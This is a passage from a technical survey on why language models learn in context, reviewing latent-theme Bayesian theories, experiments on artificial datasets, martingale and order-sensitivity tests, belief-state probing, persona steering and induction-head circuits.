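Training may favour an explicit record of the theme even though the loss doesn't require one. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study a simplified model in which contexts and next tokens share hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female. They prove that, in part of the training problem, gradient descent makes all the vector differences for one concept parallel, so the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". The proof holds the context vectors fixed and simplifies the loss. Its concepts also apply to a single prediction rather than a whole document, so the result makes it only somewhat more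 plausible that models record themes explicitly.

### Prompts that join unrelated examples

A prompt with examples is unlike the ordinary documents discussed so far, and Xie and colleagues set out to solve the problem this poses. Their prompt consists of n examples separated by a delimiter, such as a line break. Each example is k tokens long, and its last token is the answer. Every example follows the same theme θ\*, but each starts afresh, so the text jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They assume that the model has fitted the pretraining distribution perfectly and ask what it predicts after this prompt.

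We can ignore the jumps for a moment. If each example is 4 times as probable under θ\* as under a rival theme, and the two themes start out equally probable, three examples give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The posterior probability of θ\* is then over 98%, so the prediction is almost the same as the one θ\* alone would give.

The jumps between examples can undo this. They are improbable under both themes, but perhaps not equally so. If θ\* gives the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" a third of the probability that the rival gives it, that jump multiplies the odds by 1/3. Suppose no boundary divides the odds by more than 3. The odds after n examples are then at least (4/3)ⁿ, which still grows but takes 15 examples to pass 64 to 1. If a boundary can divide the odds by as much as 5, the lower limit is (4/5)ⁿ, which shrinks, so the odds are no longer guaranteed to grow.

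Xie and colleagues state the condition in logarithms, where factors become sums. For every rival θ,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

Here KLⱼ is the average evidence for θ\* over θ from the j-th token of an example, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. A factor of 4 is 1.39 nats, a factor of 3 is 1.10 and a factor of 5 is 1.61. The terms on the right are upper limits on the evidence lost by starting an example in an unusual state and by including the delimiter. When the condition holds, the posterior odds of θ\* over every other θ grow without limit as n increases, and the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one for the task.

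The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The right-hand side assumes the worst case, whereas a boundary that is equally unlikely under both themes doesn't affect the comparison between them. The worst case can also be very pessimistic. The start term is log(1/c), where c is the smallest probability that θ\* gives to any starting state. With 100 hidden states, as in the experiment below, c can't exceed 1/100, so this term is at least 4.6 nats. Unless the delimiters happen to favour the right theme, the guarantee then holds only if each example favours it by more than 100 to 1, though a model could do well with much weaker evidence.

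Longer examples help because each token adds evidence, while the boundary penalty applies only once per example. At 0.2 nats per token and a penalty of 1.1 nats, an example needs at least 6 tokens to outweigh its boundary. Input tokens count as well as answer tokens, so the kind of question in a prompt can help reveal the task. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of length on GPT-3 by having it guess the last word of passages of 200 to 300 characters. Five examples of that length gave an accuracy of 69.8%, and five of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7%, even though the longer ones resembled the test passages less. Repeating the five short examples didn't help (69.6%), while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The gain from longer examples is in the predicted direction, but it is under one point and reported without an error margin.

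Some rival themes may be too similar to θ\* for the condition to hold, for instance when themes vary continuously. The posterior may then never settle on θ\*, but this matters less because themes that can't be distinguished using the examples also make similar predictions. Under further assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

### The GINC experiment

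To test whether trained networks behave like the perfect model, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC, which has five themes and 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each. Each hidden state pairs one of 10 entities with one of 10 properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. The entity stays the same from one step to the next at least 90% of the time, while the property keeps changing in a way that depends on the theme. After training networks on these documents, the researchers tested them on prompts with 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The correct answer was always the most probable token under the prompt's theme, so an ideal predictor could reach 100% accuracy.

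Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. This held for both transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network without attention. Three changes to the set-up made in-context learning fail. When all training documents came from a single theme, adding examples did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed when transitions were random, so that the training data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no themes to infer, and when prompts came from five themes absent from the training data.

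The failures with one theme and with random transitions best support the account, because those conditions remove the theme and leave most other features of the data in place. The failure on new themes suggests that these networks could only select from what they had already learned. We would need evidence from large language models to tell whether they share that limit.

With 64 examples of 10 tokens each, the networks reached these accuracies (in percent, with 95% intervals):

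| Network | Pretraining loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 50-token vocabulary | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2 ± 5.7 | 67.4 ± 4.7 | 92.8 ± 1.9 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2 ± 7.1 | 84.6 ± 3.0 | 98.4 ± 0.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7 ± 3.4 | 88.7 ± 1.6 | 98.1 ± 0.5 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 95.8 ± 1.5 | 99.2 ± 1.1 |

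A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer hidden states share a token, so the token reveals more about the state.

Going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 81% to 85% at the same pretraining loss, and Xie and colleagues suggest that size helps beyond its effect on the loss. This is weak evidence, because the intervals overlap and the larger transformer does no better with 150 tokens. The LSTM is stronger evidence that accuracy depends on more than the loss, since it reached 96% with a slightly higher loss than the 12-layer transformer. Xie and colleagues think this may be because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models.

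The comparison also shows a gap between the theory and trained networks. A perfect fit to the pretraining distribution determines the prediction after any context with nonzero probability, however small. But prompts with unnatural jumps are so rare among ordinary documents that a network with a nearly perfect fit could handle them badly while barely increasing its loss. Two networks with equal loss can therefore differ a good deal on prompts.

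The GINC networks also shared some oddities with GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An ideal predictor of GINC text may also depend a little on order, since the last hidden state of one example carries over into the next, but Xie and colleagues don't work out how much. In a version with 12 themes and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, though it recovered with more. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format lowers accuracy at first, which would fit the idea that the boundaries between examples make prediction harder.

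### Which assumptions carry the weight?

The argument depends mainly on multiplying odds, which works for any mixture of themes in which examples are roughly independent once the theme is given. So it matters less that real text does not come from five hidden Markov models.

Other assumptions matter more. The task must be one of the pretraining themes, and the result on new themes shows what can happen when it isn't. Every transition must have some probability under θ\*, because a single transition with zero probability would permanently rule out the right theme. The delimiter can't be too characteristic of the wrong theme. The guarantee also applies only in the limit of infinitely many examples, while real prompts are finite.

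Only the last of these is easy to relax. Suppose the right theme predicts every answer with certainty, has a prior of 1/1000, and the inputs and boundaries are equally probable under all themes. The right theme alone then contributes 1/1000 to the probability that the predictor gives to all the correct answers together, so that probability can't be lower. Whenever the predictor's top choice is wrong, it gave the correct answer a probability of at most 1/2. Ten such mistakes would bring the joint probability to 1/1024 or less, which is below the 1/1000 minimum, so the predictor makes at most nine mistakes, however many examples there are. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of themes. With a prior of one in a million, for example, it is 19 mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe a related bound by Jeon and others, in which the error is at most log(N)/τ for a mixture of N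 components and a context of length τ.

In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove a result that holds for a finite number of examples and accounts for the boundaries between them. It covers any mixture of themes, not just hidden Markov models, and allows for imperfect pretraining. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks and the required confidence rises.

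They call their assumptions mild, but some of them are demanding. Every token must have a probability above some constant c₂ in every context, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₂ can't exceed 1/50,000. The proof's main lemma requires the evidence per example to exceed 8 × log(1/(c₁c₂)). Here c₁ measures how independent two passages are across a line break, and is at most 1. Even with perfect independence, the threshold is at least 87 nats per example, while odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 1.39 nats. The best answer's probability must also exceed every other answer's by at least 4(1 − c₁²), which is 0.76 at c₁ = 0.9 and can't be met when c₁ is below about 0.87. As with Xie's condition, in-context learning may work when these requirements fail, but then the theorem doesn't explain it.

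The theory's allowance for imperfect pretraining is also limited. The trained model's probabilities may be slightly wrong, but they must be close to the true ones in every possible context, including the strange ones that prompts create. Results on GINC suggest that networks with similar losses can differ in those strange contexts.

The lemma still holds if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the inputs can identify the theme on their own. The model then answers using what it learned about that theme in pretraining. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, in this setting, is more about identifying a task than learning it. They leave tasks outside the pretraining mixture as an open question.

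### Themes composed from parts

A fixed list of themes fits poorly with a model that people can prompt with tasks not on the list. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (Hahn and Goyal, 2023) replaces the list with a grammar. The hidden theme is now the tree of operations that produces a document. Operations include "take a country", "name its capital" and "repeat for several countries", and the grammar can combine them without limit. A tree's description length is its number of nodes, and trees with more nodes can be exponentially less probable.

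Given a prompt that pairs countries with their capitals, an ideal predictor assigns a probability to every tree that could have produced it. One tree might produce the pairs by coincidence, and another might alternate between largest cities and capitals in a way that happens to match so far. The tree that repeats "country, capital" needs the fewest parts, so it soon has most of the posterior probability, and the predictor outputs the next capital. The training data doesn't have to contain this exact list, as long as the operations occur somewhere in it.

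If we add up the predictor's mistakes over prompts with 1, 2, …, n inputs, the average total is at most of the order

R_n + D

where D is the description length of the task and R_n measures how much complexity it adds to repeat an operation n times. The logic is the same as in the count of mistakes above: every error rules out some structure, and a simple structure has only so many simpler or equally simple rivals. The hidden constant depends on the grammar, the separator and the average document length, but not on the number of objects in the world or the number of examples. With few objects, the bound may be too loose to tell us anything.

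The error rate is guaranteed to reach zero only if R_n grows more slowly than n. Lists keep R_n small, but in an ordinary context-free grammar, where each part of a sentence expands independently of the others, R_n is infinite for any n above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Hahn and Goyal argue that Xie's model implicitly has the same requirement. The model can move from one person to another within a biography theme but never to a different theme, so it assumes that similar passages about different people tend to appear next to each other.

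The theory also covers prompts that show intermediate steps. Suppose a task applies one function and then another. If the model must answer without intermediate steps, the bound depends on the length of the combined description of both functions. If the examples include the intermediate result, each step has its own bound, which depends only on the function used in that step. Putting the intermediate result after the answer doesn't have this benefit, because the model must already have computed both steps together.

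Hahn and Goyal trained transformers of up to 85 million weights on artificial worlds with 30 objects and 10 functions between them. For each world, they generated 500 million tokens in each of four ways. Networks trained on data modelled on GINC couldn't do the test tasks. Networks trained directly on lists of inputs and outputs learned only to apply a single function. Networks trained on documents that each came from a new hidden Markov model did better than chance on some logically more complex tasks. Only the fourth kind of data, which was compositional, led to broad success. Accuracy was nearly perfect on single functions and other simple tasks, but only above chance on two-way classification. Tasks with longer descriptions tended to need more examples, as the theory predicts. The networks could even combine two functions that had never occurred in the same training document.

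The failure of the GINC-style networks doesn't contradict Xie's result, because the tests were different. But it shows that themes in the data aren't enough for flexible in-context learning, and that the kind of theme matters. The compositional documents, though, were unusually repetitive short programs. Hahn and Goyal added the repetition to make up for the lack of shared vocabulary and grammar. How much natural text resembles these documents is an empirical question.

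### Choosing examples, and learning a context from one document

If examples work by revealing a theme, some should work better than others. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (2023) uses this idea to choose examples. Its theory uses a causal graph with three variables and doesn't restrict the form of the distribution. It proves that a finite number of examples chosen using the hidden theme can make the predictions optimal. In practice, a small language model selects the examples, and larger or different models can then use the same ones. The paper reports that this works for text classification and mathematical word problems. This transfer between models is some evidence that the selected examples carry information about the task and don't just exploit a quirk of one network, but other accounts of in-context learning could also allow for some examples working better than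 others.

All of these results describe an ideal predictor, or one that is assumed to be close to ideal. Kong and colleagues ask how well a deep transformer, trained on a limited number of documents, could do on text with a hidden context. Their model splits the score of each possible next token w into two parts:

p(next = w | context) ∝ exp( g(recent tokens)·φ₁(w) + h(recent tokens)·φ₂(w) )

The function g is the same for all documents and represents general regularities of language, such as that "nice" continues "the weather was" better than "cat" does. The function h is the theme, and a new one is drawn for each document. Both φ₁ and φ₂ turn tokens into vectors, so that words with similar meanings can get similar scores.

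Those vectors are essential because a document is too short for a model to learn its particular patterns by counting exact repetitions. Vocabularies have roughly 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. In a document of 10,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each token occurs 0.2 times on average, and each pair of neighbouring tokens 0.000004 times. But if "beer" and "wine" have similar vectors, evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

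Kong and colleagues derive bounds on the transformer's error in terms of its size, the vocabulary, and the number and length of the documents. Their model keeps g and h within fixed limits, so it can't make most tokens nearly impossible, as they are in real text. They don't intend the model for generating text. The bounds apply only to the last token of each document.

The proof includes a procedure for estimating the hidden context. Attention can approximate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical statistical method that predicts by averaging past outcomes, giving more weight to those that arose in similar circumstances. For text, this means finding earlier places in the document where the preceding tokens resembled the current ones and averaging what came next. The average carries information about the document's theme, although the procedure never picks a theme from a list.

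## Do trained models infer hidden themes as probability theory requires?

The hidden-theme account describes how an ideal predictor would use a text. To test whether trained networks come close to this ideal, researchers mostly use sources far simpler than prose, such as coin flips, because they can calculate the ideal prediction and compare it with the network's.

### Forecasts that shouldn't drift

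After three red draws, the urn from the earlier example holds four red balls and one black, so the chance that the next ball is red is 4/5. If it is red, the urn will then hold five red balls out of six, and if it is black, four out of six. The chance of red on the draw after that is therefore 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6, which is 4/5 again. Imagining a draw adds no information about the urn, so on average it can't change the forecast.

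Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built a test on this. A predictor has the martingale property if, after n observed items, it gives the same probabilities for every later item:

p(item n+1 = z | first n items) = p(item n+k = z | first n items), for every z and k

To estimate the right-hand side, the researchers let the model generate k−1 items, record its prediction for the next one, and average over many runs. Suppose a model forecasts red with probability 0.9 instead of 5/6 after one more red ball. Its average forecast after one generated draw is then 4/5 × 0.9 + 1/5 × 4/6, or about 0.85, which is higher than the original 4/5 even though the model has received no new data.

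Any exchangeable predictor has this property, because if order is irrelevant, its predictions for item 51 and item 100 must be the same after it has seen 50 items. A model that lacks the property therefore can't be inferring a hidden variable that makes the items independent, such as the bias of a coin. Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a drug trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, the company has a language model simulate the other 50 to decide whether to stop early. If the forecasts drift, the decision can depend on the order in which the model simulates the patients.

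They tested Llama 2 (7 billion weights), Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue a list of random values many times, then checked whether statistics of these continuations fell within the range that a Bayesian reference model produced.

| Data in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 coin flips | 25 | Most models within the range; GPT-4 the main exception |
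| 50 coin flips | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| 100 draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 50 | Clear deviations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients described in words, each with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated |

Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They had tried to make the test lenient by removing outliers and keeping most continuations short, so that an occasional accident in a long continuation wouldn't determine the outcome.

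But the test only applies to a predictor that treats the items as exchangeable, and an ideal predictor of web text might not. If it gave some probability to 1, 0, 1, 0 being an alternating pattern, it would make different forecasts for the fifth and sixth items and still be perfectly Bayesian. Fifty random flips would rule out most simple patterns, but they can't rule out that the list's statistics will change later, as they often do in lists on web pages. The deviations therefore exclude Bayesian predictors that treat the items as exchangeable, which are the kind we'd want for simulating patients.

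GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had extra training to follow requests (instruction tuning), did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that the tuning may be the reason. The hidden-theme account concerns what pretraining produces, so deviations that later training introduced would count less against it.

### What order sensitivity costs

The order of examples can also change a model's answer directly. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference over exchangeable examples, and ask how much it costs in prediction loss. Let b be the ideal prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples appear in order g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Then

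average over g of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

The left side is the average extra loss from using one arbitrary order. J is never negative, and it is zero only if the order makes no difference. Suppose the ideal probability of a 1 is 0.7, and the model gives 0.8 with one order and 0.6 with the other. The model is Bayesian on average over the two orders, so KL(b‖q̄) is zero. But it isn't Bayesian for either order alone, and the average extra loss, which here equals J, is 0.036 bits (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

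Chlon and colleagues measured the loss on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. After 256 random binary digits, the 7-billion-weight model lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the ideal, and the 14-billion-weight model lost 0.011. With four possible symbols, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Before scoring, they mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions, which prevents very large penalties.

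They also checked whether simple counting would explain the predictions equally well. The raw frequencies in the prompt are a poor match when there are few examples, because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. With four symbols and four examples, the 7-billion-weight model's predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the raw frequencies. Adding 1 to every count first shrinks this difference to about 0.01 bits. An ideal Bayesian also adds 1 to every count when all biases are equally likely beforehand, as in the urn example, so this experiment can't distinguish inference from counting with 1 added.

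Order effects can be noticeable even when losses are small. An inequality in the paper implies that, with an average loss of 0.02 bits, the root-mean-square difference in the probability of a 1 between two random orders can be as large as 17 percentage points. The effect was much smaller on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. With 8 examples in 16 random orders, the probability of the right answer typically varied by 1.6 points, and averaging over the orders lowered the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats. But when the prompt contained separate pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging over orders lowered the loss by 0.10 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B.

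Much of the order sensitivity seems to come from the way transformers number positions. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the numbering within each example, without changing the weights or the tokens, the variance between orders on the binary task fell by a factor of about 21, while the loss rose by 0.02 nats. In a control task where the first example mattered because it came first, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, so models need information about the order of examples for some tasks. The researchers also trained small networks from scratch and found no order effect in those without position numbers, but those networks pooled their inputs in a way that ignores order by design.

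These results don't contradict the martingale tests. Chlon and colleagues score predictions that follow real data, whereas the worst drift on coin flips came after a long stretch of the model's own output. Small errors also add up to 2 bits over 100 predictions at 0.02 bits each, enough to shift the odds between the model and the ideal predictor by a factor of 4.

### How fast should evidence accumulate?

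A Bayesian predictor must also learn at a particular rate. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, worked out the learning curve it should have. In the simplest version, each example has probability p₁ under the right task and p₀ under the alternatives, and the right task has a prior of r. After n examples, Bayes' rule gives

p(next example) = [r p₁ⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − r) p₀ⁿ⁺¹] / [r p₁ⁿ + (1 − r) p₀ⁿ]

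With p₁ = 0.9, p₀ = 0.3 and r = 0.01, the next example has a probability of 0.31 at the start, 0.57 after four examples and 0.89 after eight. Each example multiplies the odds by 3, so a prior 100 times smaller delays the rise by about four examples but doesn't lower the curve's final level. Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted constant, because an example may provide more or less evidence than one full update.

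They first trained small transformers on GINC, the artificial dataset with five themes, and fitted this law and three non-Bayesian curves to the results. All four fit the full learning curves about equally well. When the researchers fitted them to only the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian law predicted the remaining points best, with an error of 0.049 relative to the average probability. The next best, a power law, had an error of 0.062. The fitted priors were roughly equal for the five themes, as they were in the training data, and longer examples carried more evidence, as Xie's theory requires.

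On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, and the other laws had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that the curves are compatible with Bayesian learning. This caution seems right, since many formulas can describe a curve that rises and then levels off.

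The law is more useful for studying what later training changes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted prior on harmful responses is lower after instruction tuning than before, but the posterior still approaches certainty with enough harmful examples in the prompt. If this interpretation is correct, the tuning made the behaviour less likely at the outset without removing what the model had learned about it. Some kinds of training change more than the prior. On GINC, training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts also changed the probabilities within each theme, including the preferred one.

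The spread of a model's guesses is another measure of how quickly it learns. Falck and colleagues estimated a coin's bias from each generated continuation and measured how much the estimates varied. An ideal predictor's spread should roughly halve when it sees four times as many flips. The spread fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the ideal rate.

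### Looking for themes in the activations

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tried to decode themes from a network's activations, since predictions alone can't show whether the network records the theme. They chose topic mixtures because these depend little on word order, so de Finetti's theorem should apply at least roughly.

In an artificial test, researchers generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from mixtures of five topics, trained a small transformer to predict the next word, and then trained a linear probe on its activations to identify each document's main topic. The probe was correct 83% of the time, compared with 87% for a topic model of the same kind that generated the documents. However, a simple table of word vectors, trained together with its probe, reached 86%. Individual words are strong evidence of a topic, so the transformer might have contributed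 little more than a distinct vector for each word.

To check whether the probe needed only distinct word vectors, Zhang and colleagues trained five transformers, each on data from a different topic model, and probed each one on all five datasets. The probes did well only on data from the topic model their transformer was trained on. If distinct word vectors had been enough, the probes should have learned the other models' topics too.

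On natural text, they had no true topics to compare with, so they fitted a topic model with 20 topics to each collection and used its estimates as the target. The probes agreed with the topic model on the main topic this often:

| Network | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, random weights | 27.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million weights | 62.4% | 88.5% |
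| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 62.6% | 87.3% |
| BERT, which fills in gaps instead of predicting the next word | 56.3% | 84.9% |

Random guessing would get 5%. Training clearly helped, but a network with random weights still got 58%, so the words and the probe can achieve much of the score without training. Llama 2 has over 50 times as many weights as the small GPT-2 but barely did better. One possible reason is that the target topics came from another model, and Zhang and colleagues say the networks are unlikely to use those same topics.

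A topic mixture also differs from a posterior, which gives the probability of each possibility. A Bayesian predictor has to keep track of these probabilities, and in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers do this. One of their data sources repeats a cycle of three steps, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A reader who starts in the middle doesn't know the current step, so each step gets a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are the reader's belief state, which changes as digits arrive. After a 1, the next step is the random digit with probability 2/3 and the 0 with probability 1/3. After a second 1 in a row, the reader knows that the random digit has just appeared, so a 0 must follow.

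With three hidden states, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the source is in one particular state. For another three-state source, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on that source and used linear regression to look for the belief states in its residual stream. They found a plane in the 64-dimensional stream in which the activations formed the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of fitting.

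The transformer also kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token. In another source, two digits are random and the third is 1 if exactly one of those two is 1. This source has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers could find this geometry only by combining the representations from all the layers. It was absent from the last layer, where only the next token matters.

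These are regressions on small networks, so they show that the beliefs are available but not that the network uses them. They also require a source whose hidden states we know, and nobody knows them for web text. Chlon and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses a simpler quantity, a running tally. A probe recovered the number of 1s so far and the length of the sequence almost perfectly. They then copied the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another with a different count. Copying it at either of two late layers moved the gap between the answers' logits 85% to 88% of the way to its value in the first prompt, while copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect. So the model uses the tally. A tally is enough for ideal predictions about a coin, but the urn also requires only a tally.

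### The speaker as a hidden variable

The author of a text may be the most useful hidden theme to infer, since the same person's beliefs and habits affect every sentence. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models infer properties of the context's likely author and use them to predict what follows. Zhang and colleagues suggest analyzing authorship next, because it doesn't depend much on word order.

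*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence on a related question, whether a model adopts a particular persona. The study used five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who thinks life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers.

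The researchers also changed the persona from inside the network, with activation steering. They took the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple m of the resulting vector to the residual stream. Their model of the combined effect, with N examples in the prompt, is

log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γN¹⁻ᵅ

Here b is the model's initial inclination, a is the strength of steering, and γ is the strength of the examples. Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model becomes more likely than not to answer as the persona after 16 examples. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, the model needs only 9 examples, and if it subtracts 1, the model needs 25. Near these points, a small change in the steering or the number of examples can abruptly change the model's behaviour.

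On Llama 3.1 8B, this formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona took over, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results. The persona's answer was yes for half the statements and no for the rest, so a vector that simply favoured "yes" couldn't have produced the effect.

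Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt. The results support a shared internal variable, but the experiment measures only yes-or-no answers and assumes that their probability equals the probability of the persona. If the prompt and the steering separately pushed the final logits towards the same answer, their effects would also add up in log odds, even without a shared variable. We would learn more from steering the model on these questions and then checking whether it wrote like a narcissist on an unrelated topic.

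Steering also has limits that the formula doesn't explain. It usually works in only one or a few layers, fails when the vector is too large, and had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than those from single questions, even when rescaled to the same length. We might have expected a stronger effect if more examples produce a stronger belief in the persona.

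### Which deviations count against the account?

A model's sensitivity to order is evidence mainly against exact inference. Its predictions can be nearly ideal on average even if they are slightly wrong for individual orderings, and a network that has to read ordinary prose can't ignore order completely.

A predictor that has never seen a theme change partway through should hold on to its early evidence, so slowness to change course isn't necessarily a failure. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then gave them prompts that began with linear examples and switched to quadratic ones. The more linear examples came first, the worse the predictions were after the switch. The examples contained no noise, so no function from training could produce the whole prompt, and Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior for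 it.

The discounting of evidence is harder to dismiss. For independent examples, Bayes' rule requires α = 0, because each example should add the same amount to the log odds on average. Bigelow and colleagues needed a positive α, which makes the hundredth example count for less than the first. This could be sensible for a model of real documents, because they repeat themselves and a tenth similar line adds little information. However, they chose α to fit the model's behaviour rather than deriving it from the training data. Each constant fitted this way somewhat weakens the Bayesian account, because a theory that can fit any learning rate doesn't predict which one the model will have.

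The kind of drift that matters most for coherence is drift as the model continues its own output. If a model infers themes correctly, its generated texts should be distributed as if someone had picked a theme first and then written from it. The probability of each theme must then stay the same on average as the text grows, even in ordinary prose, where order matters. Suppose an opening favours a travel article over a recipe by 5 to 1. Out of 600 continuations, about 500 should be travel articles. If 590 were, the model would be treating its own guesses as evidence. The martingale tests found drift of this general kind in models from 2023 or earlier, but they used lists of numbers and didn't test themes in prose.

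## How do attention heads continue patterns found in the context?

The tally that Chlon and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B combines information from many earlier positions, and only attention heads can bring that information together. The best-understood circuit of this sort is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers. It predicts the next token by retrieving the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared.

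### The circuit, step by step

If each word and the full stop is one token, "Lind" is a good guess for the next token after "Marta Lind locked the bakery. Marta". The model can't have learned this invented name in training, so it has to get the name from the context.

Attending to the first "Marta" wouldn't help. Information only moves forward in an autoregressive transformer, so that position contains nothing about the word that came next. The head needs to attend to "Lind" itself. But an attention score depends only on what the stream holds at the two positions, and "Lind" alone has no connection with "Marta". The circuit gets around this in three steps:

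1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the stream. The position of "Lind" now also holds "comes after Marta", and the position of "locked" holds "comes after Lind".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Marta", with these records. Only the one at "Lind" matches. If the match gives a score of 6 and the other six positions score 0, "Lind" gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 6), or 98.5%, of the attention.
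3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Lind".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head copies the position number of the previous "Marta" and the induction head attends to the position after it. "Induction head" therefore refers to a behaviour that more than one circuit can produce. Researchers usually identify these heads by running the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where neither grammar nor memorised phrases can help, and measuring how much each head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed it the first time.

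### What changes when the circuit forms

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. At first, the models' loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, but this gap jumped to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training curve had a visible bump. Models with one layer never formed induction heads, and their gap did not jump.

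The change also made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model was much better after the change at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. But it was worse at finishing the first "Mrs Potter", where we'd expect copying to produce "Dursley", the word that had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two things that happen together need not cause each other, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction easier. An attention score compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. They replaced each key kⱼ with a mixture

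s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This gives every position information about its predecessor without a previous-token head. One-layer models now acquired the improvement, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. The researchers then removed individual heads from small trained models. In models without feed-forward networks, almost all of the benefit of distant context came from the induction heads.

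They had no ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

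The alternative explanation that "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents as most convincing is that large models can also contain other circuits that combine heads across layers. If these circuits form during the same period of training as induction heads, their effects could be wrongly attributed to induction heads. The evidence also concerns loss that falls later in the context rather than learning tasks from examples.

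### Ablations on tasks with examples

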